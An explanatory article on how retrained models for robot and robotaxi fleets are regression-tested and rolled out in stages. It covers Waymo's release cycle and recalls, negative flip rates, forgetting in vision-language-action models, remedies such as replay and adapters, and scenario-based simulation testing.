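# Staged rollout and regression testing of retrained robot fleet models

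## How a retrained model reaches a robot fleet

Companies that run fleets of self-driving cars or other robots usually install copies of one trained model in all their machines. To improve the machines, they retrain the model on new data and send the new version to the whole fleet. That version may be better overall but worse at some tasks, so engineers use two precautions from ordinary software development. In regression testing, they run the new version on situations the old one handled. In a staged rollout, they send it to successively larger parts of the fleet, with a check between stages.

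A release is one numbered version of the model and its surrounding software, sent to the robots as a unit. A regression is something the old release did correctly and the new one does wrongly. Most of the public evidence on how well staged rollout and regression testing work comes from driving, and much of that from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. Its cars carry passengers without a human driver, using an automated driving system (ADS), which is the hardware and software that drives the car. There is much less public evidence for robot arms, humanoids and household robots.

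### One release from start to finish

Suppose passengers complain that robotaxis wait too long behind double-parked delivery vans. This example is invented, but companies describe the steps that follow.

Engineers first need to find the relevant stretches of driving. Nobody can watch millions of miles of it a week, so an AI model called the Critic makes the first pass through the driving logs and flags poor driving, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Engineers pull out the flagged events, and automatic labelers sort them. For each event, the company generates a better alternative, in this case a smooth path around the van, and uses it as training data.

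Waymo then trains a large "teacher" model, which is too big to run in a car, and a smaller "student" model, which learns to imitate the teacher and is the one used for driving. A student can match its teacher closely on ordinary streets and still fail in situations that are rare in the training data, so a skill can also be lost in this second round of training.

The student and its surrounding software now make up a candidate release. Engineers run every candidate through a scenario suite, which is a stored set of situations, each with pass criteria. One scenario might contain a van and an oncoming car, and require the robotaxi to go around the van without getting in the car's way. Trouble on the road is an obvious source of scenarios. In 2023, after very heavy fog caused problems for its cars in one San Francisco neighborhood, Waymo tested a newer release on the same situation and found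 that the car would now get through.

Simply replaying recorded traffic is a poor test here, because the recorded cars don't react to the robotaxi. If the robotaxi pulls out and a real driver would have braked, the recorded car still doesn't brake. Developers therefore use closed-loop simulation, in which the model's actions change what happens next.

A higher total score can hide new failures. Suppose the old release passes 9,900 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one passes 9,930. The new release may have fixed 70 old failures but failed 40 scenarios that the old one passed. Each of those 40 is called a negative flip, and engineers can find them only by comparing the two releases case by case.

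Some companies also run a candidate model in shadow mode, where it receives live sensor data on a robot but controls nothing. Engineers compare its choices with what the robot or a human driver actually did. This tests the model on real streets without putting anyone at risk. But as with the replay, the candidate's choices are never carried out, so engineers can't see what would have happened next.

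Waymo then combines its measurements with expert judgment and deploys the new version only once its safety framework confirms "the absence of unreasonable risk". Independent judgment is particularly useful here because the model that drives, the simulator that tests it and the Critic that grades it all derive from the same underlying Waymo model. If that model has a blind spot for, say, a police officer's hand signals, all three could in principle share it, and the test would miss the problem. Waymo warns of the general problem of a driver "grading its own homework", and it has added a separate onboard layer that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law.

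After approval, the release goes out over the air (by wireless download), first to a canary group, a small part of the fleet that runs the new release while the rest stays on the old one. To move on to the next, larger group, the release must meet a set of conditions called a promotion gate, such as a normal rate of software restarts over a fixed period. Sanghi (2026), in *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*, objects to the alternative of updating every machine at once because it exposes the most vehicles when engineers know least about the release. Sanghi works on perception software at Cyngn, a maker of industrial autonomous vehicles, and draws on practical experience, but the article gives no failure counts. Waymo's two accounts of its own cycle stop at deployment and give no stage sizes.

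The company monitors the fleet throughout and can respond to a fault with a rollback, a hotfix or an operating restriction. A rollback returns the robots to an earlier release. It only helps if that release lacked the fault, and in this case it also brings back the waiting behind vans. A hotfix is a small correction released outside the normal schedule. An operating restriction bars the fleet from certain roads, weather or tasks while the fault remains. Waymo used one in the spring of 2026, when its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo had no finished remedy, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. According to a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, all affected cars had this interim update by April 20.

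Researchers have built much the same loop for general-purpose robots. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) starts from a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a text instruction into robot movements. Deployed robots send back data from their work, and training on the pooled data improves one shared model. The robots then run the improved model and collect more data.

The loop can also run much faster than a car company's. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studied learning across 96 robots on tasks such as folding clothes and assembling a stool. Data collection, training and distribution overlapped, and robots received updated versions of the model during deployment. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The researchers then tested on held-out robots whether task success had improved. This is a sensible test of learning,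 but checking whether other skills got worse requires a separate measurement, which may be more urgent for a company with robots in people's homes.

### Why nobody can read the change

Staged rollout and regression testing would be less necessary if engineers could inspect a retrained model and see what retraining had changed. They can mostly do this with ordinary code. An engineer who shortens the permitted wait behind a stopped vehicle from twenty seconds to ten can search for every place the program uses that number. Code patches can have harmful side effects too, but engineers can read the code and have a limited number of possible causes to check.

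A trained model is a function f(x, θ), where x stands for the sensor input and θ for the parameters, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The output is a path or a movement. Training measures the model's error L on a batch of examples and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here η sets the size of the step, and ∇L lists how strongly the error responds to each parameter. Any parameter with some influence on the error moves. Now take a situation x that has nothing to do with delivery vans, such as a tram letting passengers off. For a small step, the model's output at the tram stop changes by roughly

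∇f(x, θ_old) · (θ_new − θ_old)

where ∇f lists how strongly that output responds to each parameter. The product is zero only if the parameters that moved have no influence at the tram stop, or if their effects happen to cancel. Nothing in the training on vans ensures either. An engineer could print out every number that changed and be no wiser about trams.

Retraining can now affect more of a robot's behavior because of how companies build these systems. Self-driving cars used to have many small models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to read traffic lights. Retraining the traffic-light model left the pedestrian model's parameters alone. Waymo has since moved to fewer and larger models, because the many small ones became impossible to maintain and large models make better use of large amounts of data. Waymo also lets the training signal run from end to end, so that a correction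 to a bad path can change the part that interprets the cameras and lidar. There are good engineering reasons for these choices, but they mean that retraining the system to handle vans better can affect nearly everything else it does.

Waymo's model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features that engineers and software can check, which a system going straight from pixels to steering would lack. These lists help catch wrong outputs when they occur, but engineers still have to run the model to find out which outputs the last round of training changed.

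### Three kinds of fault

If the van release goes out with a fault, the fault could be one of several kinds, and the tests that find one kind may miss another.

Forgetting is the loss of a learned skill because later training changed the parameters that supported it. For example, a car that used to wait behind a tram while passengers stepped down into the road may pull around the tram after training on thousands of examples of passing stopped vehicles. Rare skills, which are needed in a very small share of operating time, are the most worrying to lose. Staying stopped for a school bus is one example. The loss of a common skill is easier to notice. Waymo reported in 2023 that its cars met an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles, so people would notice within hours if a new release no longer yielded to sirens. But a test suite without a tram scenario would not detect the tram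 error, and a canary group may go weeks without meeting that situation.

A second possibility is a behavior shift, a change in how the robot usually acts. New data or training causes it, and it may not show up as a failure on any single test. For example, a robot running the new release goes around vans after four seconds instead of ten. It also drives a little more assertively everywhere else, taking smaller gaps at junctions and setting off sooner at crosswalks. Each of these maneuvers passes its test, but pedestrians used to the old timing may still be surprised. Pass-or-fail scenarios are close to useless for detecting such shifts, so engineers have to compare how the two releases behave across many ordinary situations. Some shifts are exactly what the company wanted, so somebody has to decide whether a given one counts as a fault.

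A changed part may also work badly with an unchanged one. For example, a retrained model might propose paths that pass a van with less room than before. An unchanged onboard safety check then rejects some of those paths at the last moment, and the car brakes halfway out in the oncoming lane, even though each part does what its designers intended. Sanghi describes a version of this problem that engineers see in practice. New perception software gives correct results but needs more computing time, and on some hardware configurations it runs too close to the limit. Sensor processing occasionally drops out or restarts, and the failures look random across the fleet.

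Real faults don't always sort themselves so neatly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's explanation of why its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. They gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or failed to recognize the zone, or both. The first is a conflict between two sensible aims and the second is a gap in perception. (In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on cars that set off again past stopped school buses, Waymo likewise mentions features meant to avoid holding up buses.)

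### One model in thousands of cars

In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives the latest weekly distance, more than 4 million miles in June. Both numbers are roughly double the estimates in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened an investigation in October 2025 and put the fleet at 2,000 vehicles driving two million miles a week. Each car therefore covers about a thousand miles a week. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At the same rate per car, that fleet would drive in a day and a half what the June 2026 fleet drove in a week, so a bad release would cause damage correspondingly faster.

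Cars on the same release share the same parameters, so if one misreads a lane closure, the others are liable to do the same. A bad batch of brake hoses might affect one car in a hundred, but ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported, citing NHTSA, that all of the almost 4,000 cars Waymo recalled over construction zones in June 2026 had the fault. Differences in hardware can change the symptoms from car to car, and most cars will never encounter the situation that triggers the fault.

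That last point makes such faults easy to miss. One of the November recalls concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers counts eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or an injury. At the June mileage, eleven incidents in forty days is about one for every two million miles of all driving. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported that California barred the cars from its freeways, Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide, and the two recalls followed within days of the state's ban. None of the eleven incidents would appear in the company's crash statistics. Over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. But these statistics cover only surface streets and pool many releases,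 so they can't show whether any particular release lost a rare skill.

The precautions in this pipeline should be judged by whether someone notices a fault before the release reaches the last stage, and a recall alone reveals little about that. The other November recall concerned cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signal but might not stay stopped. 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's notice, lists the affected software as any version older than a September 17 update. Waymo therefore had a fix about two months before the recall became public, but the fault had already reached the whole fleet. It is unclear whether retraining caused the fault or every earlier release had it too. If the earlier releases had it, it was not a regression, and comparing old with new could not have caught it. Recalls are also a biased sample, because faults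 that engineers catch in simulation or in the canary group seldom become public, which makes the system's failures far easier to count than its successes.

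## How retraining loses rare skills and changes behavior

The van release could lose the tram skill even if the new data contained no trams. If that happened, the average error, which engineers watch during training, would hardly change.

### How training on vans can erase trams

Many of the parameters that help the model recognize a tram also help it recognize buses and vans. The model also uses the same parameters to plan its path whether a large stopped vehicle is a tram, a bus or a van.

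At each step, the training program draws a batch of, say, 1,000 recorded frames, in which vans are now much more common than before. It then adjusts the model so that its planned paths are closer to the recorded ones, which go around the vans. Each step makes the model slightly more likely to go around any large stopped vehicle, including a tram. A tram frame in the batch would counteract this, because the model's error on such frames has grown. Without tram frames, the change accumulates, and after some thousands of steps the model plans to pass a tram at a stop where it used to wait.

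Keeping the old tram frames in the data helps less than one might expect. If p is the share of frames that show the rare skill, the average error is

L = (1 − p) · L_common + p · L_rare

and the gradient splits in the same way. With p at one in 100,000 and random draws, a tram frame turns up in roughly one batch out of a hundred. The average error is just as insensitive. Suppose it stands at 0.5, and the error on tram frames rises from 0.5 to 10.5, so that the car gets trams completely wrong. The average rises by 0.0001. If the van clips lower the common error by 0.01, that gain is a hundred times larger than the loss, and an engineer looking at the training curve sees a better model.

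Trams don't look much like vans, so a large model could learn to respond differently to each if it trained on enough tram frames. When only one frame in 100,000 shows a tram, mistakes on trams add very little to the average training loss, so training does little to teach the distinction.

### When ordinary driving shifts

A model that learns from human driving copies the patterns in its examples, so whoever chooses the examples also sets the habits.

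Suppose the drivers in the old data wait an average of 2.0 seconds after a pedestrian has cleared the car's path before setting off from a crosswalk. If training minimizes squared error, the model's best output in a given situation is the average of what the drivers did there. The company now adds an equal number of clips from drivers who waited 1.4 seconds, and the average falls to 1.7. Relabeling can also shorten the wait, for example if annotators start marking any wait over three seconds as hesitation and a tool replaces those waits with shorter ones. So can a filter that drops clips where riders complained about a slow trip. The car still passes every crosswalk test after any of these changes, because the test suite requires a wait of only 1.0 second.

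If most hard braking in the logs is a false alarm, filtering all hard-braking clips out of the training data makes the ride smoother, but it also removes the clips in which a child ran into the road.

Robot developers rescale recorded movements to a standard range before training, and they scale the model's outputs back when the robot runs. The choice of scale is easy to overlook, but it can affect how reliably skills carry over. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, tried three ways of choosing the scale for robot arms that learned one task after another. Keeping the first task's scale throughout worked best. When the scale varied between tasks, the same output number could stand for different movements, and skills didn't carry over reliably even when the model had learned each task.

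### Two ways to count losses

Researchers who train a model on a sequence of tasks usually measure forgetting by backward transfer (BWT). Let c(j,k) be the score on task j after the model has trained on tasks 1 to k. After K tasks,

BWT = 1/(K − 1) · Σ [c(j,K) − c(j,j)], summed over j = 1 to K − 1

Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in each old task's score from its score just after the model learned it. A BWT of −20 means old tasks lost 20 points on average. Some papers flip the sign and report negative backward transfer, so a positive number means forgetting.

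BWT has a serious weakness for release decisions because it leaves out the model already in service. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) built the *ContinualDrive* benchmark around this problem. They used two driving planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which turn a map and a list of nearby road users into a path. They treated one version of each as the deployed model and updated it on seven groups of recorded driving in turn. Across 12 PlanTF runs, BWT was −0.007 on a closed-loop driving score from 0 to 1, which looks like no forgetting, but the final models scored 0.135 below the deployed one. Almost all of that loss was already present just after the model trained on each group, and BWT measures only changes after that point.

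The negative flip rate (NFR) compares the old and new models directly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined it for image classifiers as

NFR = (1/N) · Σ 1[old model right on case i, new model wrong on case i]

where N is the number of test cases and 1[...] equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Suppose a suite has 10,000 scenarios, and failures fall from 300 to 200:

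| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old release passed** | 9,580 | 120 |
| **Old release failed** | 220 | 80 |

The new release reduced total failures by a third, from 300 to 200. It fixed 220 of the old failures and left 80, but it also added 120 in cases the car used to handle correctly. These new failures make up most of the remaining 200 and give a negative flip rate (NFR) of 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

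If the new release's failures were unrelated to the old one's, it would fail 2% of the 9,700 scenarios that used to pass, or 194. It actually fails 120 of them. Yan and colleagues divide the actual rate by this chance rate to get a relative NFR, here about 0.62. The new release has preserved the old one's successes better than chance, though not by a comfortable margin.

Flips on this scale can occur without new data. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both got 78.3% of test images right, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them, so replacing one with the other would produce an NFR of about 5.2%. In the same 12 runs of the PlanTF driving planner, later updates turned 116 passes into failures on previously learned groups and 117 failures into passes. Two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on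 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. An engineer therefore needs to know how many flips rerunning the same training produces before attributing 120 to the new data, although a new failure affects the passenger the same way whether the data or the seed caused it.

### Do robot models forget?

VLAs are built from vision-language models (VLMs), which are trained on huge collections of images and text, by training them further to control a robot. Two 2026 studies appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether VLAs forget old tasks.

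Huihan Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained two vision-language-action models (VLAs), Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. The models learned ten tasks in sequence in each of four suites, using experience replay, which mixes stored examples from each earlier task into later training. With about 20% of each old task's data stored, GR00T's success rate on old tasks fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points and Pi0's rose by 1.6, while three small models without pretraining lost between 13 and 25 points. With 2% stored, the VLAs lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small models 40 to 50. With 0.2% stored, every model forgot the old tasks almost completely.

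Zhu and colleagues tested π0.5, a successor to Pi0, on physical arms. They collected 4,000 human demonstrations of ten tasks, five for one arm and five for two, such as hanging a cup on a rack and folding a T-shirt. They scored each task from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps. With plain sequential fine-tuning, which trains the model on each new task's data alone, backward transfer (BWT) was −81.0 for the one-armed tasks and −68.6 for the two-armed ones. The score for hanging the cup fell to zero, while a model trained only on that task scored 97.5.

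They argue that standard benchmarks overstate retention. The tasks in LIBERO share one robot and similar surroundings, so learning a new task disturbs the old ones less than it would in real deployment. Developers often include benchmark data in a VLA's pretraining, so a model that appears to retain a skill may be recovering it from pretraining. Earlier studies also computed the movement scale from the whole task sequence in advance, which gives the model information about tasks it hasn't been trained on yet.

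These objections are reasonable, but the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Huihan Liu and colleagues also ran their VLAs without replay, and the losses were about as bad as those on the physical arms. With replay, forgetting almost disappeared in both studies. In *Simple Recipe Works*, however, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found almost no forgetting even without replay. They trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and learns from whether it succeeded. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

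| Study | Training | Replay | Points lost on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huihan Liu and colleagues, simulation | Demonstrations | None | 70 (Pi0), 75 (GR00T) |
| Huihan Liu and colleagues, simulation | Demonstrations | 20% | −0.7 (Pi0), 0.4 (GR00T) |
| Zhu and colleagues, physical arms | Demonstrations | None | 81 (one arm), 69 (two arms) |
| Zhu and colleagues, physical arms | Demonstrations | 20% | −1.5 (one arm), −1.9 (two arms) |
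| Hu and colleagues, simulation | Demonstrations, LoRA | None | 79 |
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | Reinforcement learning, all weights | None | 41 |
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | Reinforcement learning, LoRA | None | 0.3 |

Negative numbers mean that old tasks improved. The scoring differs between the studies, so gaps of a few points mean little, but learning from demonstrations without replay lowered scores on old tasks by about 70 to 80 points in every case.

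Reinforcement learning differs from training on demonstrations because it learns from the model's own actions. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the model chooses action a in situation s. Training on demonstrations follows the average of ∇log π(a|s) over the demonstrator's actions. This raises the probability of those actions no matter how unlikely the model was to choose them, which can require large changes. The reinforcement learning here follows the average of A · ∇log π(a|s) over the model's own actions, where A measures how much better than expected an action turned out. An action that the model almost never tries has almost no influence on this average, so the model moves away from its old behavior only gradually.

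Model size also affects forgetting. If the old model sits near a minimum of its error on old tasks, a parameter change Δ raises that error by roughly ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F (the Fisher information matrix) measures how sensitive the old tasks are to change in each direction. Hu and colleagues measured this sensitivity in the direction that a new task moved the parameters, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.02 for their seven-billion-parameter VLA and 0.16 for a 12-million-parameter network. The small network's measured forgetting was only 11 points, but its final average success was 13%, so it had little performance left to lose.

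The effect of overlap with the pretraining data is harder to judge. Huihan Liu and colleagues trained one Pi0 model that had seen images and text but no robot data, and another with no pretraining. With 20% replay, both forgot almost nothing, though the one without pretraining learned the new tasks less well, averaging 66% success against 86% for the standard Pi0. Memorized robot data therefore can't be the main explanation for the low forgetting at that amount of replay. With 0.2% replay, the standard Pi0 forgot less than the other two, so memorized robot data is a more plausible explanation there.

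Comparing results by the amount of stored data can also be misleading. With a 0.2% store, Zhu and colleagues saw a loss of only 9 points, while the loss in simulation was nearly total. But for a one-armed task, their 0.2% was one complete demonstration, which is probably far more useful than the ten scattered moments stored in simulation.

Huihan Liu and colleagues also found that forgotten skills come back quickly. Pi0 regained its old peak after 6 to 11% of the original training steps, which means much of the knowledge must have survived. This helps with repairing a model, but not with a robot already running the faulty release. These studies also had separate data and a separate test for every old task. A fleet won't have those for a skill that appears in one of every 100,000 logged frames unless somebody thought of that skill.

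### Losing what the base model knew

Robot training can also damage the general visual understanding that a VLA inherits. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested the VLM Qwen3-VL before and after training it on robot data alone. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects appear in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which is different from losing the ability to recognize objects. Mixing in general picture questions at a one-to-one ratio didn't prevent the decline.

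Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, found much the same in OpenVLA, a published robot model. It scored zero on ten of twelve tests of visual understanding, including one on reading text in images where its base model had scored 42.5. They then trained a different VLM with LoRA, writing the robot's movements as ordinary text, such as an instruction to move forward by some centimeters. This model kept over 85% of its original performance, but it took a median of 6.1 seconds to generate one round of actions, which is too slow for a moving car.

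Losing the ability to answer questions about pictures matters for a robot arm if the same knowledge helps it handle unfamiliar objects. Yu and colleagues gave their robot model a second, frozen copy of the vision-language model to use while it learned to act. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 55% to about 65%. A single model of twice the size reached only 56%, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. But running two models takes more memory and computing on every robot.

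### Measurements on driving models

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, looked for the same loss in driving. To find rare scenes they scored each object or road feature e by

r(e) = log[(N + α)/(n_e + α)]

where N is the number of images, n_e the number that contain e, and α a small constant. Something that appears in one image in 100,000 scores about 11.5, and something in half of them about 0.7. They added up the scores in each image, corrected for long lists of objects, and checked the rarest scenes by hand to arrive at 1,000 test images. In some of these, a driving model called RecogDrive overlooked curbs and rocks that its base model had recognized, and it planned unsafe paths.

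Training all the weights caused severe forgetting. Models trained with LoRA or with some weights frozen forgot less but did worse at the driving tasks. An AI judge scored written answers about still images, so the test can't show how often a car would have hit a rock. But the results suggest that a model can get worse at recognizing rare hazards while it gets better at ordinary driving.

Models that predict where other road users will go also lose earlier skills when they are trained on new tasks. *H2C* (2025) measured the miss rate, the share of predictions that landed too far from the truth. For a model with no protection against forgetting, the miss rate on the first task reached 50.4% after training on two more tasks.

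The planner benchmark by Li and colleagues is more relevant to a fleet company because it tests each update against the deployed model in closed-loop simulation. In 24 runs, no final model measurably beat the one it was meant to replace. The worst case was a Diffusion Planner update that trained small modules added to a frozen model. Training last on a group of recordings labeled "stationary" cut the driving score from 0.823 to 0.318. The updated planner failed 28 of the 48 scenarios that the deployed one had passed.

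When the same group came fourth out of seven, the collapse occurred at the fourth update, and the fifth largely reversed it. Testing only the final model would have missed most of the damage, but a company that ships every update would have had the fourth model as a release candidate.

The recordings came from a public data set that the researchers had divided up, not from a fleet's successive releases, so the results may not apply to a fleet. The researchers also left out a common technique that averages the weights during training, and leaving it out may partly explain the collapse.

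### Retraining on everything

Sequential fine-tuning starts from the old parameters and trains on new data. A company can instead train a fresh model on all its data, old and new. This overwrites nothing, so strictly speaking nothing is forgotten, but the release can still have regressions. A new random start produces its own set of errors, as the two identical image classifiers did, and examples of a rare skill can become a smaller share of the data. If the company doubles its data without adding trams, the share of frames that show one falls from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000.

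A compromise is to start from the existing model and train on all the data together in shuffled order. In the planner benchmark, this recovered much of what sequential training had lost. PlanTF scored 0.480 instead of 0.258, and Diffusion Planner scored 0.822 instead of 0.318. The deployed versions still scored higher, at 0.528 and 0.823 respectively. Training in sequence therefore explains much of the damage, but not why retraining failed to improve on the deployed models.

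On the physical arms, joint training averaged 83, compared with 97 for sequential training with replay over the same number of steps. Pressing a button suffered most, scoring 33 when the model learned all five one-armed tasks together and 100 when it learned that task alone. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the tasks' gradients. However, this was a single training run, and Hu and colleagues found joint training slightly ahead in simulation. Retraining on everything may not be the safer option, even though it is more expensive.

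### Remedies and what they cost

Replay, which mixes old data into training, has the best evidence behind it. It requires storing that data, and in the experiments on physical arms it lengthened training for each later task from 4,000 steps to 5,000. When 5% of batches came from old data, the one-armed tasks still lost 21 points. At 20% they lost nothing, and at 50% old tasks improved but the model learned new ones less well. When training alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks, Zhu and colleagues had to raise the share to 30% and draw two-armed examples twice as often, because training one arm taught the model to keep the other still.

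Replay mainly protects performance in situations covered by the stored recordings. Li and colleagues left one group of recordings, on high-speed driving, out of both training and replay. With replay, Diffusion Planner forgot little on the groups it trained on, but its average position error on the high-speed group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 meters. More than half of that rise came with the first update, before replay had started and when the weight averaging also changed, so the lack of replay can't explain all of it. Still, a company shouldn't expect replay to protect performance at tram stops if it hasn't stored recordings of them.

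Data weighting makes rare frames count for more in training. With a weight of 100, a skill that appears in one in 100,000 frames has about as much influence as one that appears in one in 1,000. The weight also multiplies the influence of any wrong label by 100, and if there are only a few dozen examples, the model may memorize them. Yan and colleagues tried a related idea, giving extra weight to images that the old model had classified correctly. This lowered the negative flip rate (NFR) slightly on one data set, from 6.4% to 5.7%, but on another the NFR rose from 7.8% to 11.1% and the overall error also rose.

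Adapters, of which LoRA is one type, leave the original weights W₀ untouched and train a small addition, so the model runs on W₀ + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with few parameters. Old skills can still be lost, because the robot acts on the sum. In the planner benchmark, another type of adapter did about twice as much collateral damage as training all the weights when the "stationary" group came up. LoRA did less harm there, though the planner still collapsed without replay. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains several adapters on hard cases only and falls back on the original driving model when the adapters' uncertainty is high. That preserves the old behavior only if the uncertainty estimate is right, and the car has to run several adapters to produce that estimate.

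Another approach, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for old tasks. It did little to reduce forgetting in the VLAs tested on LIBERO. Pi0 lost 61 points with it and 70 without it, while GR00T lost slightly more with it. In the reinforcement learning experiments, where there was hardly any forgetting to prevent, average success in one suite was 66% with the method and 81% without it.

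Engineers can also penalize negative flips directly. Yan and colleagues add this term to the ordinary training error:

Σ (α + β · 1[old model right on case i]) · D(new output, old output)

D measures the distance between the two models' outputs. The constant α keeps the new model close to the old one on every example, and β strengthens this effect where the old one was right. The best version cut the NFR between two models of the same design from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many models lowered the NFR to 1.7% but required running about 16 times as many parameters. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that protecting old categories can also leave a classifier too weak on new ones.

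These results come from photographs, each with one correct label, but driving situations rarely have a single correct response. The old release waited ten seconds behind a van. If that wait is labeled correct in the training data, the penalty will discourage the new release from dropping a habit the company wants to change. Someone has to decide which of the old release's habits were correct before the penalty can be used to preserve them.

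## Scenario and simulation tests for driving models

No training method guarantees that a new release can still do everything the old one could, so engineers have to test it. They do much of this testing for self-driving cars in simulation, because nobody can stage thousands of near-collisions on real streets.

### From a road event to a test

Suppose a robotaxi running the old release is passing a double-parked van when the delivery driver jumps out in front of the robotaxi. It brakes hard and stops a meter short. The company then retrains the model to pass vans more readily, so engineers want to know whether the new release would also stop in time.

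Engineers start by cutting the event out of the car's log. The clip might contain twenty seconds of camera, lidar and radar data, the map, and the positions of everyone nearby. The engineers then turn the clip into a scene that a simulator can run, in which the delivery driver and the surrounding traffic each follow a path over time.

A single event is a weak test because the new release could pass it and still hit the delivery driver if he jumped half a second later. Engineers therefore create variations of the event. Five walking speeds, five moments for the jump, four distances between the car and the van, and three lighting conditions make 300 scenarios. Ten factors with five settings each would make nearly ten million, so engineers have to choose which scenarios to run.

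The most informative variations are close to the limit of what a good driver could manage. Suppose a car travels at 11 meters per second (about 25 miles per hour), starts braking after half a second and slows by 7 meters per second every second. Its stopping distance is

11 · 0.5 + 11² / (2 · 7) ≈ 14 meters

Almost any release will pass if the delivery driver lands 40 meters ahead, and no release can stop in time if he lands 5 meters ahead, so most of the variations should use distances in between.

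A careless variation of a failed scenario can test a different problem from the original. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure in simulation and has a language model propose changes to the route, the weather or the other road users. Fixed rules turn the proposals into runnable scenarios, and people check whether each new failure has the same cause as the original. In one case, the original failure was a collision with a road user in the car's path, but when the language model worked only from the failure's label, it produced a scenario in which the car ran a red light. Compared with asking a language model directly, the full method raised the share of variations that kept the original cause by 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance. When borderline cases were also counted, the gain was 10.6 points, which is more convincing.

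Each scenario also needs pass criteria. The obvious one is that the vehicle avoids contact, and engineers can require it to keep a minimum distance, limit harsh braking or obey a traffic rule as well.

Engineers then run the old and new releases on every scenario, preferably several times, because results can vary between runs. Suppose the old release fails 5% of runs on one scenario and the new release fails 25%. With a single run of each, engineers would see a pass turn into a failure only 24% of the time (0.95 × 0.25). With 100 runs of each, they would expect about 5 failures against 25, which is hard to miss. Finally, people review the scenarios where the releases differ and decide whether the new behavior is worse.

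### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo built and used such a suite before it started driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The account is four years old but gives unusually specific numbers. The suite covers situations in which another road user does something surprising and the robotaxi has to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo tests separately for other problems, such as broken sensors.

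The engineers began with scenarios from Waymo's existing service in the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, and looked at how the new cities differed. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more common in San Francisco. Scooters and skateboards passed close to the car at speed 17 times as often in the new areas. In one scenario the engineers added, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

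Staff acted out many of the scenes on a closed track while a car recorded them, and used mannequins where people would have been in danger. Engineers could then change positions or speeds in simulation to make a scene more urgent. For scenes that were too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with light rail, they simulated the sensor data as well.

The finished suite had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict and compared the candidate release with a reference driver, a computer model of a sober person who never looks away from the danger. The release had to do at least as well as this driver in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury, and it met that standard.

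The reference driver is a demanding benchmark in some ways. Unlike real people, it doesn't look away, and it gets the result of braking, swerving left or swerving right, whichever works best, without having to choose in advance. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk for the driver who had to respond.

A new release can beat a human benchmark and still be worse than the old release. Suppose the reference driver has 60 collisions in a group of 370 scenarios, the old release has 20 and the new one has 40. The new release passes the benchmark comfortably, even though it has twice as many collisions as the old one.

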